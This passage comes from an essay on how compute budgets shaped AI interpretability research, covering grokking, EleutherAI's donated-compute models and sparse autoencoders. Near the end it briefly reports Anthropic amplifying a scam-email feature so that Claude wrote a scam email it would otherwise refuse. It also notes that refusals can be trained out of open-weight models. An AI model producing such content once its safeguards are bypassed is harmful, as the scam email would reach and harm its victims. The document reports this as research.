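The second circle raises the winner's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. Extra circles matter much more with 113 numbers, because a single circle would give the runner-up a score of cos(360°/113), or 0.998, against the winner's 1. Nanda's network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

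The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. The network performed much worse when Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies, but slightly better when they deleted all the others.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks at MIT on addition modulo 59. Transformers use attention to move information between positions in their input. A standard one-layer transformer used Nanda's algorithm, which they called the clock, but a variant with its attention held constant used a different algorithm, the pizza.

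A pizza network also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, it reduces the right answer's score from 1 to 0.62. For 1 + 4, the score is only 0.22. When the inputs are almost opposite each other, their midpoint lies near the centre, where the lines cross and are hard to tell apart. Networks compensate by running the pizza algorithm on several circles at once. The MIT network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

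On individual circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Quanta Magazine reports that about 40% of the algorithms the MIT team found were versions of the clock or the pizza, and that the team could not decipher the rest.

This complicates the use of interpretability for safety. Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, so an explanation of one may not fit the other. Something similar seems to happen in large models. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) describes models that follow different procedures for variations of the same task, and others in which many separate groups of components do the same job.

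### Gradual changes behind a sudden jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track it as it formed, using two measurements. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples when those five are removed. Removing them should increase the error only a little if the network relies on memorized answers, but a lot if it relies on the circles.

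During the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training answers. From then until about step 9,400, the training and test error curves stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the circle algorithm was taking over. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorized answers and test error suddenly dropped. The drop therefore followed about 8,000 steps of steady progress that the usual curves did not show.

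Nanda and colleagues call such quantities progress measures, a term that Boaz Barak and others had introduced in 2022. They matter for safety because they might warn an AI developer before a model acquires a dangerous ability. Developers usually monitor training by plotting a model's average error over a wide variety of text, and that curve tends to be smooth. Nanda and Lieberum speculated that it is the sum of many small jumps, each from the model acquiring a different ability. If so, a smooth curve could hide the sudden arrival of one ability.

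So far, though, researchers have mostly had to understand the finished mechanism before they could measure progress toward it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged this limit and also could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still describes progress measures as something researchers typically derive after training and then apply to earlier versions of the model. It says researchers have demonstrated these measures most completely in grokking. A warning system for large models would need measures that can be defined in advance.

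Later work has confirmed much of the explanation and widened its scope. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts how examples in other networks quickly overturned some researchers' suspicion that grokking was peculiar to transformers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found it in linear regression. The 2026 review keeps the idea that solutions compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues used that idea to predict "ungrokking", which they then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too little data.

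Some details have changed or remain unsettled. Nanda suggested that the network multiplies its sines and cosines largely in its ordinary neurons, but Welch found more evidence of multiplication in the attention layer. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda's networks never grokked modular addition without it or some other form of regularization (a constraint that favours simpler solutions), but OpenAI's million-step run had no weight decay.

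It is also unclear how far these findings apply to large models. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks now do. Nanda, who went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer expects anyone to reverse-engineer a large model completely. In a later review of his own write-up, he argued that it was valuable mainly for proving that researchers could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and that it drew people into the field. He thought others were too interested in grokking itself, and he told one admiring commenter that he would not count the project as significant alignment work.

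### Slack in hardware and slack in supervision

The forgotten run used little hardware. If it lasted five days on one GPU, it took 120 GPU-hours, or about $250 at the 2024 H100 rental price of a little over $2 an hour. Many university groups could have afforded that, and an older chip would have cost less.

Slack in supervision mattered more than spare processors. A laboratory has this slack when no manager, colleague or automatic rule ends an experiment that looks finished. A university cluster can have plenty of idle GPUs and still cut off a job when the time its user requested runs out. A student who requested six hours on such a cluster would have lost the run after six hours, but she could have made the discovery on a GPU under her desk.

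OpenAI's supervision was loose only in that nobody stopped the run. According to Quanta Magazine, automatic tests kept checking the model on unseen sums, which is how the rest of the team learned of the jump. If the tests had stopped when the researcher left, the team might have deleted the model without looking at it again.

Efforts to save compute could remove this kind of slack. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, describes work by Irina Rish's group in Montreal. The group found that networks that later grok show oscillations early in training, and Rish suggests stopping runs that lack them. This would usually save money, but a rule based on the known signs of grokking could also end a run before it did something nobody had seen.

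Nanda had a different kind of slack. He had free weeks, a grant and nobody to object that studying addition modulo 113 was a poor use of his time. Burda and Edwards had reached their goal by an unexpected route, a type of discovery that Yaqub named after Merton, but it took someone with Nanda's training in interpretability to explain what they had found.

The experiment needed so little compute that researchers without large clusters could study grokking too. Groups at MIT, the Australian National University, the University of Maryland and elsewhere published follow-ups within about two years. This fits the expectation that low compute requirements bring in newcomers, although there is no comparison group. Researchers may also have turned to tiny networks because these were easy to study, which would help explain Nanda's complaint that grokking gets too much attention.

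### Would a planned experiment have found it anyway?

A systematic test of longer training runs would probably have revealed grokking sooner or later. In Nanda's set-up, the network finished memorizing after about 1,400 steps and generalized at around 10,000, so a researcher who trained it for ten times as long as seemed necessary would have seen it generalize. Researchers also had a reason to try longer runs, because Barak and colleagues had reported in 2019, as MIT Technology Review notes, that a network's performance on new data could get worse and then improve again with more training.

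Researchers normally stopped training once the error on unseen data began to rise. In OpenAI's division experiment, that error rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so anyone who checked during that time would have had more reason to stop. Someone planning longer runs might easily have trained for ten times the usual length, found nothing in that setting and given up.

A deliberate search would also have cost more than the accidental discovery. If a team had tried ten training fractions, repeated each three times and let every run go for five days on its own GPU, it would have used 3,600 GPU-hours, costing a little over $7,000 at the same rental price. OpenAI could easily have paid this, but an academic with four GPUs would have had to tie them all up for more than five weeks, with no particular reason to expect a result. Using weight decay or running several small networks on one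 GPU would have reduced the cost considerably.

The accident therefore probably brought the discovery forward, perhaps by months or a year or two, rather than making it possible, though no rival discovery gives a date for comparison. Without the accident, the explanation might have been delayed less than the discovery. Nanda found the explanation seven months after the OpenAI paper, during a break that ended when he joined DeepMind around the beginning of 2023. If the paper had come out a year later, he might have been busy with other work, but at least one other researcher had shown that they could find the algorithm without him.

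## EleutherAI: language models trained on donated cloud capacity

Grokking appeared in a network that fits on one GPU, but some things safety researchers want to study occur only in models with billions of parameters, which few individuals could afford to train. In 2020 the best-known model of that size was GPT-3. OpenAI sold online access to it but did not release its weights, the numbers it had learned in training. That July a group of volunteers, soon to be called EleutherAI, set out to build an open equivalent. They worked together on the chat service Discord and relied on companies to donate computing power.

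### What the donors gave and what they got

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, still had access to a large number of TPUs, Google's AI chips, from an earlier project on GPT-2. The access came through the TPU Research Cloud, a Google program that lets researchers use TPUs for free. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI recalls that a few members wanted to see how far they could get with this allocation and did not expect to get very far. They trained two models called GPT-Neo, the larger with 2.7 billion parameters, then left both in storage for months because they thought nobody would care about such small models.

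In January 2021, the second donor, the cloud company CoreWeave, agreed to supply enough GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, work on a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. The volunteers had already planned to do the last two, and no money changed hands. Stella Biderman, who later became EleutherAI's director, told members that CoreWeave liked open-source code and wanted to break the monopoly of Microsoft, which had an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

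CoreWeave also got a product from the deal, which produced the model GPT-NeoX-20B. A week before EleutherAI published the model's weights, customers could already try it on goose.ai, a service run by CoreWeave and a start-up called Anlatan. According to EleutherAI's history of its second year, one of the engineers who had worked on the cluster's network went on to build that service.

CoreWeave was building a GPU cluster for this project, so those GPUs were not idle, and a global chip shortage delayed the cluster for months. It is less clear whether Google's TPUs were idle. While EleutherAI waited for CoreWeave, it used what it called its "spare TPUs" to train GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. EleutherAI had permission to use these TPUs and no other plans for them, but Google may well have had other uses for them. As far as the published history shows, nobody at Google had to approve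 GPT-J in particular, which would make it a good example of discretionary compute.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wondered in Import AI's *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021) who at Google was providing the compute and what they thought of the project. At least some of Google's engineers knew about it, since GPT-J's acknowledgements, reproduced on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, thank the TPU team for early access to a new way of using the chips. That early access also gave Google a demanding tester.

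The only machines EleutherAI described as unused were some GPUs it had connected to a chatbot. By July 2021, the chatbot had generated more than 35,000 pictures for members.

### The models and the hardware

| Model | Released | Parameters | Hardware | Main donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 256 TPU cores for about five weeks | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 96 A100 GPUs for roughly 80 days | CoreWeave |
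| Pythia | December 2022, revised March 2023 | Eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion | 32 to 256 A100 GPUs per model | Stability AI |

The GPT-J training time comes from InfoQ (2021). *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve servers with eight GPUs each. The training run was under way by about 10 November 2021 and ended in late January, so it used around 184,000 GPU-hours. An academic with four GPUs would need more than five years to match that.

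Pythia used more compute. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours. They trained every size on two versions of the same text, one with near-duplicates removed. Then they retrained everything because the first round had small inconsistencies, such as different batch sizes for different models. They did not expect the corrections to change any finding, and they report that none changed. The total came to 544,280 GPU-hours, half of it for retraining to make the experiment cleaner. A researcher who had to justify each run in advance might have struggled to get compute for the retraining.

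The donated compute was still limited. Training outcomes depend partly on chance because each model starts from random numbers, and researchers usually check for this by training several copies. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 copies would cost about $10 million, so they trained one copy of each model.

The donations brought in newcomers. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Members usually ran first experiments on their own and could ask for shared GPUs once they had worked out what a project involved. This took less effort than a formal grant application, but members could not use the GPUs entirely as they pleased.

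Compute alone did not keep the group going. Activity fell so far between April and July 2022 that members wondered whether EleutherAI was finished. EleutherAI attributes the decline to several leaders leaving for paid jobs, at OpenAI and elsewhere, and to others following the activity to new organizations. Biderman concluded that volunteers were learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year while EleutherAI asked them to work for free. With support from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, she helped contributors find funding for part-time work.

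### What an interruption costs

Preemptible compute from a cloud company works much as it does between departments at Alibaba. After the owner reclaims a machine, the job restarts on another from its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to continue training. The job then repeats any work it had done since that checkpoint.

Saving often wastes time on saving, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each interruption. Suppose a save takes δ minutes, interruptions come every M minutes on average, and the job works for T minutes between saves. It spends about δ/T of its time saving. An interruption falls, on average, halfway between two saves and so costs T/2 minutes of work, which is T/(2M) of the total. The share of capacity lost is therefore roughly

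δ/T + T/(2M).

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the rule that John Young published in 1974:

T = √(2δM).

If a save takes 2 minutes and interruptions come every 6 hours (360 minutes), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 360), or about 38 minutes.

| Time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
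| 38 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 2 hours | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

A loss of about 10% is worth accepting if the machines are free or half price. But the formula leaves out the wait for a new machine, and when GPUs are scarce, that wait can be much longer than the time spent repeating work.

Research that consists of many small, independent runs copes well with these conditions. If a team trains a hundred small networks to study grokking and the owner reclaims one machine, the other 99 runs continue. But the GPUs training a large model exchange results at every step, so losing one server stops them all. If each of twelve servers independently goes down every 6 hours, a run that needs all twelve stops every 30 minutes. Young's rule then calls for a checkpoint every 11 minutes, and the run loses about a third of its capacity. The loss would be smaller if the owner tended to reclaim all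 twelve at once, because the run would be interrupted less often.

EleutherAI's checkpoint settings suggest that it did not expect to lose its machines. GPT-NeoX-20B saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, or about every six hours. If each save took 2 minutes, that interval would be ideal if interruptions came about 26 days apart. With an interruption every 6 hours, the run would have spent nearly half its time repeating work.

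The run crashed more than once because the disk filled up. The team wanted to keep every checkpoint for later study but had not set aside enough storage, so someone had to move old files by hand, and they sometimes forgot.

### What the checkpoints made possible

At first, EleutherAI promised the 20-billion-parameter model's checkpoints to anyone who asked and, by its own account, received "zero serious requests". Having to ask may have put people off. The model's size may also have deterred them, since Black and colleagues recommended a pair of high-end consumer GPUs just to run it and far more hardware to fine-tune it.

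Pythia's checkpoints were free to download, and the smallest models could run on an ordinary computer. Within a week of their release, two papers had cited the models and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI about them. Biderman and colleagues saved each model 154 times: once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. Among the other open model families they reviewed, GPT-Neo offered 30 checkpoints per model, BLOOM 8 and Meta's OPT 2. All the Pythia models were trained on their text in the same order, and a published tool shows what text each model was trained on at every step. A researcher can therefore compare a model just before and after it was trained on a particular passage.

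They first used the checkpoints to study memorization, which matters because a model may repeat private or dangerous text from its training data. Several of the researchers had expected models to memorize passages seen late in training more often than early ones, since the model has less time to absorb them into its general knowledge. USVSN Sai Prashanth of EleutherAI tested this by giving models the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each training passage and checking whether they continued with exactly the next 32. Memorized passages were spread evenly through training, as if by chance. A developer therefore can't prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting it at the beginning, so that the developer can notice the problem before paying for the whole run.

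Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, used GPT-J to show that a model does arithmetic better with numbers that are common in its training text. Lintang Sutawika, of EleutherAI and the software company Datasaur.ai, then used Pythia to study when this effect emerges during training. He gave models four worked examples of multiplication and compared their accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with their accuracy on the rarest tenth. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 13 percentage points early in training to 76 at the end. In the 160-million-parameter model, it never exceeded about 11, mainly because that model could hardly multiply at all. A large model can therefore appear to have learned multiplication when it has learned it mainly for common numbers, and a safety test built from common examples could mislead in the same way.

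The third study altered the training itself. Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI and Yale, Herbie Bradley of EleutherAI and Cambridge, Oskar van der Wal of the University of Amsterdam and others repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender stereotyping on the two tests they used, with little harm to the models' general performance. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch took 33,500 GPU-hours, but repeating the last 7% would take only about 2,300. Someone with four similar GPUs could, in principle, do that in less than a month.

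Because these studies used only one copy of each model, some details, such as the exact point at which an effect appears, could be accidents of a single run. Pythia's wider value has come from other researchers using it for many purposes, including training sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into more understandable parts. Nora Belrose, who joined EleutherAI after hearing about its interpretability work, wrote that she "definitely couldn't have done" much of her research without its compute and volunteers.

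Company researchers also benefited. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google, based a 2022 study of memorization largely on GPT-Neo. Google had far larger models, but EleutherAI had published both GPT-Neo's weights and its training text, so anyone could check the study's results.

Large open models would probably have arrived soon without the donations, perhaps only a few months later. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model in February 2022, but by the end of that year it was in a three-way tie for sixth, and Meta and the BLOOM project had released models about the size of GPT-3. The detailed training histories are harder to replace, because better-funded groups had the hardware to produce them but did not publish anything comparable.

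### The objection that open models spread capabilities

Publishing weights also helps people who want to build more powerful AI or misuse existing models, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. EleutherAI responded to this concern in 2021 with *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which argues that some safety research, especially interpretability, requires access to the model itself. It also argues that models of GPT-3's size seemed safe enough to study in the open, because GPT-3 had been in use for a year without a catastrophe.

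EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that simply building a larger model would work. It said that well-funded organizations could then copy GPT-3, and that keeping smaller groups away from the technology would mainly hinder research into defences. It also reasoned that if volunteers could build such a model in their spare time with donated compute, almost anyone could.

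But the volunteers are a poor example of "almost anyone". They had hardware from two companies, took about 19 months, and ended with a model roughly a ninth the size of GPT-3. Meta's release of a GPT-3-sized model in May 2022 is better evidence that wealthy organizations could catch up. The 99% figure is a guess, and the essay gives no calculation for it.

The risk of releasing an open model and its value for safety research both depend heavily on how far it is behind the best private ones. Black and colleagues accepted that their release might speed up capabilities research but expected the effect to be small, and they warned that their argument depended on the circumstances of that release. EleutherAI also said it would not publish a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. On this reasoning, models are safest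 to publish when they are least useful for studying new dangers. That may be acceptable for studying questions such as how memorization works, which smaller models can help answer, but less so for studying abilities that only the newest models have.

Not all of EleutherAI's members stayed with this approach. Leahy left in 2022 to start Conjecture, an alignment company, and EleutherAI's history half-jokingly lists wanting to "not share infohazards" among his reasons. EleutherAI itself now works on reducing the risk from open weights, and by November 2026 it listed among its main projects safeguards that survive attempts to fine-tune them away. Such safeguards would weaken the objection considerably, because at present a user with the weights can often train refusals away.

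### Free compute in a tight market

EleutherAI no longer depends on leftover allocations. It became a non-profit in early 2023, with funders that included Stability AI, Hugging Face and CoreWeave, according to The Decoder. Biderman told a US Senate forum, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, that EleutherAI had also shared a grant of time on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, and its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times.

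Google's programme also continues. Its *Researcher Spotlight*, still online in July 2026, features thanks from recipients, including a former MIT doctoral student and contributors to a popular collection of image-recognition models. Google has long asked recipients to share their results publicly, much as CoreWeave asked EleutherAI to.

But donating GPU time now costs companies more. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices per GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. A company that gave away 184,000 GPU-hours would forgo about $370,000 at $2 an hour, and about $480,000 after a 30% rise. CoreWeave also needs a volunteer group's praise less than it did in 2021, since Meta and Anthropic are now among its customers.

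When compute is scarce, the price of preemptible machines, often called the spot price, tends to rise, and owners reclaim the machines more often. If interruptions came every 2 hours instead of every 6, the smallest possible loss in the earlier example would rise from about 10% to about 18%, not counting longer waits for a replacement. A researcher on a fixed budget would therefore get fewer hours and less work out of each hour.

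Shared academic pools are less exposed to these prices because their members already own the machines. The National Research Platform connects computers at universities across the United States, so researchers on one campus can run jobs on another's hardware. In September 2026, Internet2 (2026), a non-profit that runs a high-speed network for US universities, announced that it was adding AI capacity to the platform with the equipment maker Cisco. A pool like this can use compute that is idle in the strict sense, by running a visitor's job on a GPU that its owner has left free. It can't recover unused capacity on GPUs that someone has reserved but barely uses, which is where Sheinberg and colleagues found much of the waste on their university cluster.

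GPUs scattered across campuses would also be inefficient for training another GPT-NeoX-20B, because they would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. They are much better suited to studying existing models. Pythia's 16 main models have 2,464 checkpoints between them, and a researcher can test each one as a separate job. If an owner reclaims a machine, only the test running on it has to start again.

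## Sparse autoencoders: one method at three sizes of budget

Researchers also used Pythia's smallest models to test a new interpretability method. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). Each run took less than an hour on one GPU. Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had applied the method to much larger models on much larger budgets. The core of the method barely changed, so the three stages show fairly directly what the extra compute added.

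### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation, for each token the model reads. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept, which makes the model harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-browser requests and Korean text.

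The usual explanation was superposition, which Anthropic researchers demonstrated in toy networks in 2022. A layer of 512 neurons can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles. Because most concepts are absent from most text, a network can give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and the overlaps will seldom cause mistakes. On this view, researchers looking for concepts have to search for these directions, which they call features, rather than for single neurons.

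Finding features matters for safety because a developer could then monitor a feature linked to deception, or weaken it. Cunningham's team also mention a more ambitious hope, "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would let a developer guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously.

### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder learns from recorded activations of the model under study. It takes a list of activations, x, and handles it in two steps:

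1. It computes f = ReLU(Wx + b). W has one row for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, f, gives the strength of every feature and usually has many more entries than x.
2. It rebuilds the activations as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where d₁ is the direction of the first feature, and so on.

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

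The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from only a few of them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but interpret a feature afterward by looking at the passages that activate it most and working out what those passages have in common.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, with directions 120° apart: citations (1, 0), dialogue (−0.5, 0.87) and Korean (−0.5, −0.87). Both neurons are polysemantic, because the first goes up for citations and down for the other two, and the second goes up for dialogue and down for Korean. The rows of W are the same three directions, with b = 0 and λ = 0.1.

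| Text contains | x | f | x̂ | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Citations and dialogue, each strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 1.2 |

In the first row, multiplying x by W gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU changes the negative numbers to 0. Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would also rebuild x exactly, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out, but they would raise the loss from 0.2 to 0.5. The penalty therefore selects the answer with only one concept.

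The second row shows why the method requires that concepts rarely occur together. The autoencoder picks the right two concepts, but at half strength, because their directions interfere. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so each overlap causes much less interference.

The penalty also makes the answer slightly too low. For dialogue alone, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 1.95 rather than at the true value of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later versions of the method try to remove it.

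### An hour on one GPU

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the first results in December 2022, while working at Conjecture. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they made artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions, and checked whether an autoencoder could recover those features. They had thought it might reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions. To their "slight surprise", it found the right ones over a roughly tenfold range of sparsity penalties, even with up to eight times as many features available as it needed.

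The results on a small six-layer language model were less clear, and the three researchers could not tell whether they had found the model's real features. They published anyway so that others could work on the problem in parallel. The code was proprietary, so outsiders had to rewrite it before they could start.

Cunningham's co-authors came from EleutherAI, the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They included Sharkey, who was by then at Apollo. CoreWeave supplied the GPUs through EleutherAI, OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and charitable funders supported individual researchers. The team studied Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. For the smaller one, they trained autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 features, each on 5 to 50 million activations. They used A40 GPUs, four of which could train nearly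 a hundred of these autoencoders a day.

They scored the features automatically. GPT-4 read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description, then GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. One feature, described as the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55, while another scored −0.11. On average the features scored higher than random directions and those found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

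In a second test, the team took sentences in which Alice gives a snack to Bob and tried to make the model behave as if the sentence had named Vanessa. They did this by altering fewer features than a standard statistical method required. But the autoencoder's reconstruction still lost much of the information in the activations. When the team substituted it for one layer's activations, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

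### Eight billion activations from a one-layer model

Anthropic's study came out a few weeks later, on 4 October 2023. It had two dozen authors, but its model had only a single layer of 512 neurons and was smaller than Cunningham's. Bricken and colleagues put the extra effort into data and features, training each autoencoder on 8 billion activations, 160 times as many as in the largest Pythia runs, and trying sizes from 512 to 131,072 features.

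More data helps with rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears about five times in a set of 50 million activations and about 800 times in a set of 8 billion. Bricken's team found that features became "sharper" with more data. When the team allowed more features, broad ones also split into narrower ones, resulting in hundreds for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics. The team was still finding rarer features with its largest autoencoder, even though the network it studied had only one layer.

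The published settings suggest that a single run did not need much hardware. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each example. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features, and each needs 512 numbers for W and 512 for its direction:

- 4,096 × 512 × 2 = 4.2 million parameters;
- 4.2 million × 6 × 8 billion = about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An A100 at 40% of its top speed would take about half an hour, or about 14 hours for the 131,072-feature version. The real times were probably longer, because a GPU training networks this small spends much of its time waiting for data. Anthropic also published 90 autoencoders and must have trained others while tuning the method. Even so, a well-equipped university group could probably have paid for the final runs.

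Staff time would have been harder to match. The paper's list of contributions credits separate people with building the infrastructure, the visualizations and the automatic scoring, and emphasizes how much work Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton put into repeated adjustments. Replicating the method was easier once it worked. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, replicated the main result on another one-layer model in time for his comments to appear alongside the paper. More than half of his features almost never fired, and nearly all of those detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

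### Millions of features in production models

Nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a model in practical use. Bricken's team had warned that an autoencoder with a million features for a layer of 10,000 neurons would have 20 billion parameters and might take more compute to train than the model itself.

In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size. If that layer were 10,000 dimensions wide, the largest autoencoder would have had about 670 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as GPT-3.

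The features were more abstract than those in the small models. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded both to insecure code and to discussions of it. When the researchers held a feature for scam emails at ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. This experiment is better evidence than a plausible description of the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. Templeton's team cautioned that a feature for deception does not show that a model deceives anyone, since the human writing used to train models includes the idea of deception.

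The larger autoencoders mainly added rarer concepts. The smallest already had a feature for honesty, while the features for scam emails and biological weapons came from the 34-million-feature run. After training, the share of features that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens was about 2% in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working features, so the largest autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones. Some of the "dead" features may have stood for concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

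Templeton's team thought their list of features was still orders of magnitude short of complete, and wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had. Cunningham's team had described the method as needing orders of magnitude less compute than training. Both statements can be right, because a partial list for one layer takes far less compute than a complete list for a whole model. But enumerative safety needs the complete list, and no company has come close to funding the compute for one.

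OpenAI followed in June. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. They kept a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing active features. This makes the sparsity easy to control. Their coauthors included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the safety team that OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute. OpenAI said that running GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations made it about as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the autoencoder missed a great deal at this scale too.

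Google DeepMind published the most useful set of autoencoders for outsiders, Gemma Scope, in August 2024. Its lead author was Tom Lieberum, Nanda's co-author on grokking. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 autoencoders that anyone can download, with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of two open models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of a third, with 27 billion.

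Google also reported using more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. That is about 6 × 10²² operations, or around 140,000 hours on A100s running at 40% of top speed. CoreWeave had given EleutherAI more than that for GPT-NeoX-20B, so a donor could have supplied the processors. Storage might have been the bigger obstacle. Google saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which would cost around $450,000 a month to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte.

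| Study | Where | Model | Features | Published scale of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | EleutherAI, MATS and others | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | 256 to 4,096 on the smaller model | Under an hour on one A40 per run |
| Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic | One layer, 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion activations per run |
| Templeton and colleagues | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, size secret | 1, 4 and 34 million | Compute plots without units |
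| Gao and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4, size secret | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | Over 30 million in total | Over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute |

### Who had the idea and who showed that it scaled

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders dates back to at least the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to model how the brain's visual cortex represents images. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a related method to a transformer. Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition described this family of methods, known as dictionary learning, as one possible way to separate a network's overlapping features.

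Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were the first to choose the sparse autoencoder for this purpose. Their report came out ten months before Anthropic's study, though some bibliographies, including the one in Cunningham's paper, date it to 2023. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's group "deserve credit" for the choice, and that Anthropic was then exploring the method as only one of several approaches. Cunningham's group applied the method to pretrained language models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and Anthropic was the first to publish results from a production model.

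The groups were in contact with each other. Bricken commented on a draft of the Conjecture report, and Cunningham commented on Anthropic's first paper. By May 2024 Cunningham was an author of the Claude study. Cunningham could not have done that work from EleutherAI, even with more GPUs, because only people at Anthropic had access to Claude's activations.

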